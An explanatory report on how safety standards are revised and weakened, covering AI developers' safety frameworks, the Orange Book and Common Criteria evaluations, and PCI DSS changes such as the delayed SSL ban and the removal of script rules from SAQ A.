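# How safety requirements get added, weakened or dropped as AI standards are revised

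## How safety standards are revised, and what counts as weakening

Safety and security standards set out what organisations should or must do to prevent harm, such as how a shop stores card numbers, which encryption a government computer uses, or what tests an AI company runs before it releases a model. Their publishers revise them every few years as technology changes, attackers find holes and companies object to costs. A new version adds some requirements, tightens or loosens others, and drops some entirely. Computer security has about four decades of such revisions behind it. AI has far fewer, but they already carry legal weight. The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which state what dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how these frameworks change between versions, Zhu (2026) notes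 that California and the European Union now treat them as a way to hold companies accountable.

A company's own safety framework serves the same purpose as a standard. As Zhu argues, it turns a disputed idea of danger into levels and procedures, and outsiders can then check the company against them. Not everyone would call it a standard, though, because it meets neither condition in the official international definition. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body".

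The single requirement is the unit that matters in a revision. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, two of the largest standards bodies, share drafting rules that define a requirement as an objectively verifiable criterion that allows no deviation if an organisation wants to claim conformance (ISO/IEC, 2021). Drafters mark requirements with "shall", recommendations with "should" and permissions with "may". *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) gives internet engineers a similar scale, in which "must" is absolute, "should" allows exceptions for a good reason, and "may" makes an item optional.

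Even a requirement worded with "shall" is not binding by itself. ISO/IEC point out that the obligation to follow a standard comes from outside it, for example from a law or contract that refers to it.

### Who can change a standard

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes encryption standards for federal computers not used for national security. NIST (2016) describes how it develops them. The most formal kind, the Federal Information Processing Standard, is mandatory for those computers once the Secretary of Commerce approves it, and many private firms follow the same standards voluntarily. NIST accepts advice from anyone but decides the content itself.

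The Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council is an industry body founded by the card brands. Under its *Standards Development Policy* (2026), an Executive Committee of senior people from the founding and strategic member companies must approve every new standard and major revision. A Board of Advisors drawn from the wider industry then votes, and a simple majority, not counting abstentions, is enough to publish. If the vote fails, the committee can amend the text and hold another ballot, in which the text passes unless at least 67% of eligible advisors reject it, each with specific written reasons. Even then, the committee can publish by unanimous vote, so the advisors can delay a revision but cannot block one that the whole committee supports. Smaller changes do not normally go to the advisors.

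The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the protocols that computers use to communicate online, has no formal members and takes no votes. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that the chair of a working group looks for "rough consensus". The group reaches it once it has answered every technical objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. If five people's concern about network congestion goes unanswered, there is no rough consensus, even if a hundred others support the proposal. At ISO and IEC, by contrast, national standards bodies vote, with one body per country.

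Legislatures can write requirements directly into law and can also regulate how others revise their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a large AI developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Apart from duties of this kind, which Zhu sets out, a company revising its own policy faces few constraints. It proposes, drafts and approves the change itself, without a vote by outsiders.

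### The steps of a revision

NIST lists the usual triggers for a revision: an order from Congress or the president, faster computers, an attack, or research that exposes a weakness. It also reviews each federal standard at least every five years, which can prompt a revision. In November 2013, allegations that one of its publications contained an algorithm with a deliberate backdoor led NIST to start an internal review, reopen the publication for comment and later remove the algorithm from the draft revision.

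The next step is to write a draft. NIST staff first announce the problem, the possible approaches and a rough schedule, and then write the draft. At the PCI council, a working group made up mainly of member companies' representatives writes it. ISO and IEC assign the work to experts nominated by the national bodies. Under the procedures in ISO/IEC (2026), a project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although it can be extended once by up to a year.

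Publishers then take comments on the draft, under quite different rules. NIST allows at least 90 days for comments on a new federal standard and at least 30 for guidelines and small revisions. It posts every comment with its response, as far as the law allows, and publicly explains every substantive change to a draft. An ISO or IEC committee circulates its draft for eight to sixteen weeks and must respond to all comments. The PCI Security Standards Council requires commenters to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can download a draft, according to its *RFC Process Guide* (2021).

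The decision may be to send the text back for another round, which NIST considers when dissent is significant. Once the text is final, the last step is the transition, when organisations move from the old version to the new. NIST can withdraw a standard at once or phase it out, and the PCI council's Executive Committee sets release dates separately from the vote on the text. Transitions deserve more attention than they get, because a strict requirement protects nobody before its start date, and a publisher can postpone that date without changing the requirement's wording.

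When a company revises its own policy, most of these steps happen in private, if at all. The public sees the new version and whatever explanation the company chooses to give. Some AI developers have replaced a file with a changed one without changing the version number.

### What can happen to a requirement

Zhu traces each commitment from one version to the next and gives it one of six fates, which work for any standard. The publisher can keep a requirement, strengthen it, weaken it, remove it, relocate it to another document, or add one that had no predecessor. New numbering and new wording of the same force count as keeping. A change is material if it alters at least one of these:

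- what the requirement covers
- the threshold or event that sets it off
- who has to act or take part
- how strongly it binds
- what the organisation has to disclose
- what follows from a given result

Weakening means a material change that makes a requirement less binding. The plainest way to weaken a requirement is to change its verb. One AI framework originally said that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) "will" be updated through adversarial testing, but a revision said it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Outsiders could check whether a company had met the original commitment, whereas the revised wording allows a company to never update its safety case.

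Revisions can also replace numbers and names with vaguer terms. Google DeepMind once described a threshold for AI that speeds up research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates". One developer replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Such changes affect more than style. ISO/IEC forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" in their own standards because nobody can verify them objectively.

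A revision can weaken a requirement by narrowing its scope, so that a rule for all models applies only to some, or by moving its deadline. The publisher can also leave the rule intact and add an exception, as OpenAI did when it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones.

Relocation is harder to judge. NIST may move the technical content of a withdrawn standard into another standard, and little changes if that standard binds the same people. If the content moves into a guidance document instead, the requirement becomes advice. Even so, Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for the German occupational safety body KAN, warn that judges and contractual partners may still think a firm should have known and followed the non-binding parts of a standard.

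### One requirement through three versions

A hypothetical standard requires AI developers to test their models before release. The requirement has four parts in version 1, and version 2 adds a fifth.

| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers shall test every model | Developers shall test every major new model (weakened: scope) | The same, unless a comparable model is already on sale (weakened: exception) |
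| Effort | At least 200 hours of expert testing | At least 400 hours (strengthened) | "Sufficient" expert testing (weakened: number gone) |
| Tester | An independent laboratory shall run the tests | Same words, new clause number (kept) | An independent laboratory may run the tests (weakened: verb) |
| Publication | Results within 30 days of release | Results within 90 days (weakened: deadline) | Only in a separate guide to good practice (relocated) |
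| Records | No rule | Developers shall keep test records for five years (added) | No rule anywhere (removed) |

Version 2 requires twice the testing on fewer models, and whether that is a gain depends on what the smaller models can do. If the whole version is treated as one requirement, it needs a single label. Zhu labels a commitment that moves in both directions as weakened and adds a flag. That choice is defensible, but it tilts any tally towards weakening, which affects how to read Zhu's finding that about three-quarters of the material changes traced in existing AI commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The tally also depends on how finely requirements are divided. Split into five parts, the change from version 1 to version 2 counts as two weakenings, one strengthening, one addition and one part kept, whereas the same change taken whole counts as a single weakening.

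It also matters which versions a reader compares. Someone who compared only versions 1 and 3 would miss the rule on records, because it was added after version 1 and removed by version 3.

### Text, practice and safety

Everything so far concerns text. Whether practice weakened is another matter, and so is whether anyone became less safe.

Under version 3, a developer might keep hiring the same laboratory for the same 400 hours because its customers insist, so its practice would not weaken even though the text did. Under version 2, the developer might have reported 400 hours but done only 150, so its practice would have fallen short of the strengthened text. Sociologists have long described organisations whose stated rules come to differ from what their staff do. Zhu draws on that work but measures only the stated rules. Evidence about practice has to come from audits, test records, inspections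 or people who were there.

Comparing the old and new texts of a standard may not show whether a revision weakened safety. ISO/IEC tell drafters to require performance instead of a particular design wherever possible. In their example, a standard for tables could require four wooden legs, or it could require that the table pass tests of stability and strength. If a revision replaces the legs with the tests, a comparison will show that a requirement was removed, though the tables may well be safer. They may also be worse, since ISO/IEC caution that important features can be left out by accident in such a switch. Some deletions make a standard stricter by removing an option, as when NIST dropped the suspect algorithm from its draft.

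A weakened text does not by itself show that harm became more likely. Showing that would require figures on incidents, breaches or failed tests from before and after the revision, and some way to rule out other causes. The text still matters because it determines what anyone can hold the organisation to later. Zhu observes that an auditor who works only from the current version accepts every earlier unannounced loosening as part of the baseline.

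### Who pushed for a change

Showing that somebody pushed for a change requires evidence that they asked for it, or something close to it, before the decision. It also requires some sign that the request made a difference, such as the publisher citing it, adopting its wording, or changing course after receiving it. Finally, it requires checking for other explanations, such as a new attack or ten other commenters with the same request.

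How much a reader can find out about who sought a change, and why, depends on the publisher's records. NIST's are good because it posts comments beside its answers, although it withholds proprietary and national security material and offers at most a summary of it. ISO and IEC committees must document their decisions and record what they did with each comment. Countries cast the votes, however, so the records may not show that a company shaped its country's position. The PCI council tells its advisors who made which comment, but removes the names when it publishes comments. For a company's own policy, public statements may be the only evidence. Statements made before the decision are better evidence than a later announcement, which gives the company's own account of its reasons.

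Votes and head counts can mislead as well. Resnick imagines an engineer who wants a standard to adopt a new algorithm that runs especially well on their company's hardware. The working group considers it but keeps the older, widely used one. The engineer then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to write in support. The chair asks each of them for new information, gets no reply, and declares rough consensus for the old algorithm. Someone counting messages would think the company had dominated the debate, even though its proposal was rejected.

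The same story shows why benefiting from a change is poor evidence of having caused it. Every firm that had already built the old algorithm into its products gained from the decision because it had nothing to replace, but most of these firms may never have commented on it. Likewise, version 3 of the invented requirement saves developers the cost of an independent laboratory, but the publisher might have dropped the obligation because there were too few laboratories to do the work. A beneficiary may even have argued against the change. Investigators can still use who gained to decide whose comments to read first.

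## Government security evaluations: from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In the late 1960s, US military agencies began to share computers among people with different security clearances. A Defense Department task force warned in 1970 that existing technology could not keep secrets from uncleared users of the same machine. The department first paid contractors to build secure systems, then in the late 1970s began to write criteria that ordinary commercial products could meet, with government experts checking the products. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) tells this history. Lipner reviewed the criteria in draft and later led secure development at Microsoft, and his verdict is closer to the vendors' view than to the government's.

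### The Orange Book and its classes

The department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. Each of its seven classes combined security features with assurance, which is evidence that a product has the protections claimed for it. The counts below come from Lipner's figures and include repeat evaluations of some products.

| Class | Name | Main demands | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
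|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None | Not counted |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual logins, audit records, no leftover data | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Secrecy labels and rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal security model, applied to the whole system | 6 |
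| B3 | Security domains | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

At C2, the owner of a file could still give it to anyone. The B classes added "mandatory" controls, which stopped a program from copying secret data into a file that an uncleared user could read, even if the owner allowed it. B2 extended these controls to every user, program and device, and required developers to look for covert channels, which are ways to leak data through side effects such as filling and emptying a disk in a pattern. A1 had the same security functions as B3, but required developers to specify the design formally and show that it matched the security model. According to a summary of the 1985 edition reprinted by the National Academies, A1 also required stricter control of changes to the system and secure delivery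 to each site.

The drafts had included a class above A1, called A2, which required verification down to the source code and security-cleared developers. The published version kept it only as a speculative section on what might come after A1.

The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), ran the evaluations. Its teams came from government and federally funded research centres. Vendors soon found the teams stricter than expected. One draft had named IBM's security add-on RACF as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 it earned only C1. People involved at the time attributed this to RACF lacking a control that kept data from deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the system too much, but a competing product had it and earned C2.

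The Orange Book required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on much more, saying they could not understand the products without it. In effect, the requirement became stricter without any revision of the standard. Vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers did not use.

### Why the highest classes found few buyers

The center expected vendors to start at C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that it most wanted, but few did. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation that year for lack of a market, and IBM stopped selling a B2 version of an operating system and gave it away.

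Lipner blames weak demand, even from government. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military email, a system built on the standard security model proved almost unusable. The classes also suited an older kind of computing. Schaefer, who helped develop them, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that they were explicitly for standalone computers.

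The government then turned to C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92". In 1987 NTISSC, an interagency security committee, issued the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, which required certain government and contractor systems to provide C2 protection within five years. It applied where users with different permissions shared a system holding classified or sensitive information. The policy did not directly order agencies to buy C2 products, though people often describe it that way. Agencies could grant written exceptions, for instance when the cost was prohibitive, but had to keep working to remove the need for them.

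The policy affected what agencies bought. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so a government customer could hardly buy one that had not been evaluated. Across all classes, two to four evaluations were completed a year up to 1991, and 17 were completed in 1994. The order set a new minimum requirement and the Orange Book kept all its classes, but the government stopped pushing for the higher ones.

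### The Common Criteria and its seven levels

The center evaluated only US vendors' products, and other countries set up their own schemes. Several European governments shared a rival set of criteria, so a company selling in both the US and Europe had to pay for two evaluations. Governments agreed to replace both sets of criteria with the Common Criteria, now an international standard. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to recognise one another's certificates up to the fourth of the Common Criteria's seven levels, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

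The Common Criteria separates a product's security features from the depth of its evaluation. The vendor writes a "security target", which lists the product's security claims and the evaluation assurance level (EAL) the vendor is seeking. The EAL shows buyers how closely evaluators examined the product. A government or other customer can write a "protection profile", which sets out what a whole type of product, such as a firewall, should do.

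| Level | Name | What it adds for evaluators to examine |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Whether the claimed functions work |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design information and the vendor's own tests |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests and controls on how the vendor develops the product |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Detailed design and source code |
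| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design written in a structured notation |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Stronger evidence for the design and tests by highly skilled attackers |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical verification of the design |

A vendor can seek EAL4 for a short list of claims, so a product with a high level may have few protections. The committee that sets US policy for national security systems warned that a product was not necessarily secure just because it was on the certified list.

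### Laboratories that the vendor pays

Under the new system, commercial laboratories took over most of the testing. GAO reported that in the United States, the vendor chose one of ten accredited laboratories and negotiated the price with it. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NSA and NIST had founded in 1997, reviewed the laboratory's work and issued the certificate. NSA tested anything above EAL4.

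A laboratory has a commercial reason to be lenient, since a vendor can take its next product elsewhere, and the same problem arises with the outside testing that AI developers promise. NIAP's review and a yearly check of each laboratory's competence were meant to limit this leniency among laboratories. But if a laboratory found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could still avoid failure by withdrawing that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

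The laboratories gave GAO sample prices and durations for evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4, none above about $350,000 or 25 months. Vendors also needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could start. Vendors saw the process as longer than the laboratories did because they counted from the decision to seek a certificate, while the laboratories counted from the signing of the contract.

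From July 2002, federal policy required commercial security products bought for national security systems to have passed an evaluation. The number of products certified by NIAP grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006. Of the 18 agencies that had bought such products, 15 reported benefits. Ten complained that the listed products were not the latest versions, and seven complained that the list lacked products they needed.

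NIAP officials told GAO that evaluations found faults in almost every product and led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited thought evaluation had improved how they developed products. But NIAP had never collected the laboratories' findings, citing nondisclosure agreements between the laboratories and vendors, so it could not show how much the program had improved security.

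### Who pushed for the retreat from higher levels

By then many people doubted whether evaluation was worth the money. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told GCN (2007), a trade publication on government computing, that the answer was "a resounding no". Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University saw some benefit but did not think evaluation was cost-effective. Jackson (2007) reported in *The Common Criteria* that a former evaluation engineer named Smith said evaluation does make products more secure. But Smith added that vendors treat taking part as a business decision, and nobody benefits if they decide against it.

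Vendors put their case in *Common Criteria* (2011), a discussion paper on the website of the network equipment maker Cisco. It lists complaints about cost, delay, inconsistent laboratories and the need to recertify after small changes. It also attributes some of the trouble to security targets, which vendors had used to narrow what laboratories would examine. It proposes that vendors, laboratories and governments write shared protection profiles together.

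The paper shows what vendors wanted, but it cannot have started the change in the United States, because it mentions that NIAP had already adopted a policy based on such profiles. NSA officials had their own reasons for the change because they found the assurance levels too subjective and hard to apply, according to Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*. Two laboratories could reach very different results on the same product, depending on what they chose to measure. NIAP therefore stopped assigning levels and had laboratories test each type of product against a fixed profile.

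Lipner writes that some other countries' schemes were also questioning the process as early as 2005, after independent researchers had shown that certified products resisted attack no better than uncertified ones. In September 2012 the committee that manages the international agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), proposed to recognise certificates above EAL2 only if they were based on a profile written jointly by several countries. CCRA (2012) recorded that every member supported joint profiles but two unnamed countries objected to the EAL2 limit.

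Some laboratories also disliked the plan. *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), by the testing company atsec, mocked the committee's repeated appeals to "objectivity" and "repeatability". Atsec took the plan as an admission that some countries no longer trusted each other's certificates at the levels they had previously accepted. The company had a financial interest, since deeper evaluations mean more paid work for laboratories, but its point about trust fits NIAP's complaint about inconsistent results.

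All 26 member governments ratified the new arrangement on 8 September 2014. According to *News and Events*, Common Criteria's official news page, after a 36-month transition members would recognise each other's certificates only if they were at EAL1 or EAL2, or if the product had been tested against a joint profile, which could include assurance requirements up to EAL4. The stated aim was to raise the general security of certified products without raising costs or delaying their release.

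The change left all seven levels in the standard. A country could still certify a product at EAL4 without a joint profile, but other members no longer had to accept the certificate. Vendors that sell worldwide therefore had much less reason to pay for the extra work.

The United States went further with operating systems, the products the Orange Book was written for. In early 2014 NIAP stated that evaluating them broadly did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and it limited evaluations to functional tests of specified features. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) is a later version of this approach, with additions such as two-factor authentication. NIAP (2023) describes agencies, vendors, universities and laboratories writing these profiles together, so vendors now help decide how their own products are tested.

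### The current edition and the European scheme

The current edition, CC:2022, came out in November 2022. ISO still publishes the evaluation assurance levels, now in a separate part of the standard. Updating profiles for a new edition takes time. In November 2025, the group responsible for disk encryption was still collecting comments on a draft that would align its profiles with CC:2022.

Members have tightened at least one rule since 2014. Certificates used to stay on the main international list indefinitely, but since June 2019 they have moved to an archive after five years. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates that year. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that British buyers and developers had little demand for them, and that evaluating single products mattered less to security than it once had. The country still accepts certificates issued elsewhere. Membership has nevertheless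 grown, reaching 36 countries in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria news page.

Under a separate agreement, SOG-IS (2010), European national agencies recognised one another's certificates for more thorough evaluations, including those above EAL4 for smart cards and some other hardware. The European Union has since replaced the national schemes with a common one, EUCC, which began to apply in February 2025. EUCC uses the Common Criteria but issues certificates at two levels of its own, "substantial" and "high", based mainly on the capability of the attacker that evaluators must imitate. Certification is voluntary unless another law or a customer requires it.

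### Lost depth or better tests?

Governments did give up on the Orange Book's original goal, a good supply of commercial systems that could hold secrets and still admit uncleared users. Lipner could find only one product from the high classes still on sale in 2014, an updated SCOMP. Vendors had stopped starting new projects at B2 and above by the early 1990s because too few customers wanted them, so the 2014 arrangement did not cause the loss. Smart cards also suggest that demand mattered, since deep evaluation survived there among buyers, such as banks and passport offices, who were willing to insist on it.

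The other reading is that governments replaced evaluations too deep to be usable with tests that many products could pass and whose results buyers could compare. For ordinary commercial software, the evidence on depth mostly supports this. Much of the work at the middle levels was examining design documents that vendors had written for the evaluators, and the certified products were no harder to attack. That finding does not extend to A1 or EAL7, where too few products were evaluated to allow much comparison.

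The claimed gains are less certain. Laboratories that run the same listed tests should agree more often than laboratories that each decide what to measure, but the members published no figures on this when they announced the reform. Vendors also did not need fixed profiles to pass in large numbers, because the US list had already grown sixfold under the old system. A fixed profile also leaves out any weakness its writers did not think to test for, and a buyer comparing two certificates would not see it.

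## Payment card security rules, 2004 to 2026

Under the Common Criteria, a vendor could skip evaluation if its customers did not ask for a certificate. Shops have less choice about card security, because a shop that breaks the card companies' rules can lose the ability to take cards. Those rules are the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data or could affect that data's security. Visa released version 1.0 in December 2004, according to the *2024 Payment Security Report* from Verizon, which also sells security assessments. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which has maintained the standard since.

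### Who has to comply, and who checks

The standard has 12 principal requirements, covering areas such as encryption, access to data, security testing and written policies. PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the version now in force, leaves it to the card brands and acquirers to decide who must comply. Acquirers are the banks that handle card payments for merchants. The brands' rules bind the acquirers, whose contracts bind the merchants. The council can therefore change a form or a date and still maintain that it does not decide what any merchant has to prove. However, the brands take part in both decisions, because they also approve the council's major revisions.

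Large merchants usually hire an assessor from a firm qualified by the council to write a Report on Compliance. Many smaller merchants assess themselves. The council offers ten self-assessment questionnaires, each limited to the requirements that apply to a particular kind of business and payment system, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *PCI SSC Clarifies Obligations for Ecommerce Merchants That Outsource Payment Card Processing* (2025) explains. Card brands can also exempt merchants from validating their compliance. Mastercard has a programme for this and widened the eligibility criteria in May 2024, according to its *Semiannual PCI Newsletter* (2024).

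### From version 1.0 to version 4.0.1

The table lists Visa's original and every version in the council's own document history, which starts at 1.2.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2004 | First version, released by Visa |
| 1.2 | October 2008 | Merged overlapping documents and made other changes |
| 1.2.1 | July 2009 | Restored a sentence deleted by mistake |
| 2.0 | October 2010 | Updated version 1.2.1 |
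| 3.0 | November 2013 | Major update, in use in amended forms until 2024 |
| 3.1 | April 2015 | Banned old SSL/TLS encryption from June 2016 |
| 3.2 | April 2016 | Moved that date to June 2018 and added rules on multi-factor login |
| 3.2.1 | May 2018 | Removed provisions whose dates had passed |
| 4.0 | March 2022 | Added 64 requirements and the "customised approach" |
| 4.0.1 | June 2024 | Corrected errors and clarified wording |

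The rules have mostly become stricter, and the text has become much longer. Version 4.0 lengthened the document from 139 pages to 360, though Verizon attributes most of the increase to added guidance.

There were also two apparently accidental silent changes, meaning material changes that the publisher's account of a revision leaves out. The first was the sentence that disappeared in October 2008 and came back nine months later. The second was a change to requirement 6.3.3, on installing security patches. PCI SSC's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) omitted it, and the council again took nine months to correct the omission. An earlier correction to the summary concerned the rule on regular password changes, a practice that research had already questioned. The summary warns readers that it does not list every revision and that they should read the whole standard.

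Industry is heavily involved in these revisions. The trade publication Digital Transactions reported that about 400 of the council's roughly 540 participating organisations sent comments in 2010. That year the council also lengthened its revision cycle from two years to three. For version 4.0, it showed participants a draft for the first time. Earlier comment rounds had covered only the version already in force.

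Outsiders can see little of this. Under PCI SSC's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), participants can read one another's comments and see which organisations made them, but only through the council's portal. The instructions are for a round held in June and July 2026 on whether and how to revise version 4.0.1. The council asked, among other things, whether AI and mobile technology called for changes to particular requirements.

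### The ban on old encryption

Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) and its successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS), encrypt data travelling between, for example, a shopper's browser and a shop. By 2014 researchers had found flaws in SSL and the earliest version of TLS that let an attacker between the two ends decrypt the traffic. NIST, which deprecated SSL that year, held that no patch could adequately repair the old protocols. In April 2015, version 3.1 of PCI DSS no longer counted them as strong encryption and gave organisations until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on them.

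Eight months later, on 18 December 2015, the council postponed the date to 30 June 2018. Gray (2015), in *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*, set out the new terms for the council:

- Processors and other service providers still had to offer their customers TLS 1.1 or later by June 2016.
- New systems had to use TLS 1.1 or later from the start.
- Everyone else had until June 2018 to switch.
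- Payment terminals could keep the old encryption even after that, if someone had verified that known attacks did not work on them.

The council gave commercial reasons. Its general manager, Stephen Orfei, said early feedback was that the switch was technically simple, but "a lot of business issues surfaced" in talks with merchants, payment processors and banks. The council wanted to protect merchants from theft "but not at the expense of turning away business", he said in PCI SSC's *PCI Security Standards Council Revises Date for Migrating Off Vulnerable SSL* (2015). Merchants were also dealing with chip cards in the United States, mobile payments and another change to browser encryption. Troy Leach, the chief technology officer, pointed to payment companies with thousands of international customers, all using different configurations.

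It is harder to establish which organisations asked for the delay. Gray thanked several for their feedback, including associations of retailers, restaurants, hotel technology companies and sellers of retail systems, a group that shares threat information among financial firms, and members of NIST. The list doesn't show what they wanted, and NIST already opposed the use of SSL. Orfei's account is the best evidence that merchants, processors and banks influenced the decision, though it came from the council and appeared with the announcement.

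HostedPCI, a payment services vendor, argued in *Why Change the TLS Migration Date?* that the council had rushed out version 3.1 and its first deadline. The council gave the strongest warning against waiting, telling merchants that anyone still using the old protocols risked a breach.

The postponement took effect before the standard changed. Until version 3.2 appeared in April 2016, the standard still gave June 2016 as the deadline, and PCI SSC explained in an online answer how to apply the later date. The delay also let merchants pass security scans with some SSL flaws unfixed. Merchants whose systems face the internet need regular scans by approved vendors, and they normally have to fix any flaw that scores 4.0 or more on a standard severity scale. Some SSL flaws scored 4.3, but until June 2018 a merchant could give the vendor a plan for switching away from SSL, and the vendor would record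 the flaw as an exception.

The council did not move the date again. Some old encryption remained in use after it because assessors could still accept compensating controls, alternative safeguards for a firm that cannot meet a requirement as written, as the security consultancy TrustedSec's *Don't Delay Migrate Today Away from SSL/Early TLS* noted. Control Gap's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 Before After Redline View* (2018) shows that version 3.2.1 deleted the notes and tests for firms still switching. These deletions did not weaken the standard, because the passages had covered a temporary allowance.

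### Version 4.0: delayed dates and a choice of methods

The council planned the delay from the start for its next major version, 4.0. Of the 64 new requirements, 13 applied as soon as an organisation was assessed against that version, and the other 51 were only "best practices" until 31 March 2025, according to *Latest Insights from the PCI Security Standards Council* (Bloomfield, 2025). Eleven of the 64 applied only to service providers.

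The requirements that applied at once included assigning responsibility for each area of security. Until March 2025, an organisation could pass without meeting any of the delayed requirements, which included protecting staff against phishing, scanning removable media for malware, and keeping an inventory of encryption keys and certificates.

Organisations had three years' notice of the delayed requirements, close to the 38 months that the SSL ban had taken to come into effect after an initial deadline of 14 months. The council kept the new date when it published version 4.0.1 in June 2024, and neither added nor deleted requirements, according to PCI SSC's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. Verizon reports that assessors were still seeing unfinished moves to version 4.0 after the old version expired in March 2024.

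Version 4.0 also introduced the customised approach, which lets an organisation meet a requirement's stated objective in its own way. The organisation has to document its method and analyse the risks, and the assessor then devises suitable tests. Under the ordinary "defined" approach, the organisation does what the requirement specifies and the assessor runs the listed tests. Compensating controls already allowed some departures, but only when a technical or business constraint stopped an organisation from following the requirement. The customised approach does not have this condition, but merchants that use the self-assessment forms cannot choose it.

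The council classified the new approach as a response to changes in threats, technology and the payment industry. It made similar edits elsewhere, such as replacing "firewalls" with "network security controls" so that newer tools would qualify. The draft went through rounds of comment, but the public record does not show whether merchants, assessors or the card brands proposed the approach.

Verizon called the flexibility "unprecedented" and warned that it brought responsibility. It also said that judging whether any requirement is in place remains "largely a matter of subjective opinion", depending on the evidence and on how far the assessor is willing to probe. That concern is greater under the customised approach, where the assessor has to devise the test. The approach puts performance before design, as ISO and IEC advise, so it does not in itself weaken the standard. Its effect on safety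 depends on the assessors, who are usually paid by the organisations they assess, much as Common Criteria laboratories are paid by vendors.

### Script rules for the simplest online shops

Two of the delayed requirements dealt with theft from online checkout pages. Shops' web pages run many small programs, called scripts, often supplied by other companies for uses such as advertising or customer chat. In e-skimming, an attacker tampers with a script to copy card numbers as shoppers type them. One such attack on an airline in 2018 affected 380,000 transactions, according to an appendix that Stephen Ward of Source Defense wrote for Verizon's report. Source Defense sells protection against these attacks, and its survey of more than 7,000 large merchants' websites found about 130,000 scripts from outside suppliers, 40% of them on payment pages.

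Merchants must list and authorise the scripts on their payment pages and check that nobody has altered them (Requirement 6.4.3), and must monitor the pages for tampering (Requirement 11.6.1). Both requirements also appeared in Self-Assessment Questionnaire A (SAQ A), the form for merchants that leave all electronic handling of card data to other companies. Many of these merchants embed a processor's payment form in their own page, inside a frame that isolates it from the rest of the page. The merchant never receives the card number, but a malicious script on its page can still show the shopper a fake form.

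On 30 January 2025, two months before both requirements were due to take effect, the council removed them from SAQ A. It also removed requirement 12.3.1, a risk analysis that supported the monitoring. The change log in CoolLife's *PCI Attestation* (2025), a copy of the form, shows that the council had added 12.3.1 only in the previous edition. The council instead required merchants to confirm that their site was "not susceptible to attacks from scripts" that could affect their e-commerce systems.

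Malone (2025), in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*, said the council removed the requirements because of feedback about how complex they were to implement. Lauren Holloway, the council's director of data security standards, said in the podcast *Guidance for PCI DSS E-Commerce Requirements Effective After 31 March 2025* that smaller merchants especially found them challenging. Neither named anyone who had asked for the removal. A task force that included card brands, assessors and representatives of small merchants was working on the same two requirements, but its job was to write guidance on meeting them.

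Malone stressed that the change did not "remove or diminish the underlying requirements", which stayed in the standard. But merchants using the form now had fewer requirements to report on. The decision also probably did not need the advisors' vote that the PCI Security Standards Council holds on major revisions.

Four security companies replied that the new condition was harder to meet than the old requirements, though all four sell services that merchants worried about it might buy. Akamai, in *PCI DSS v4.0.1*, read the condition as covering a merchant's whole website instead of just its payment pages. The consultancy AccessIT Group said the council was "raising the bar". The assessor usd wrote in *PCI Council Released Update of SAQ A* that merchants that could not meet the condition would have to use a longer form with over 100 additional requirements. Jscrambler complained in *Navigating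 SAQ A Changes* that the council had not described the attacks it had in mind.

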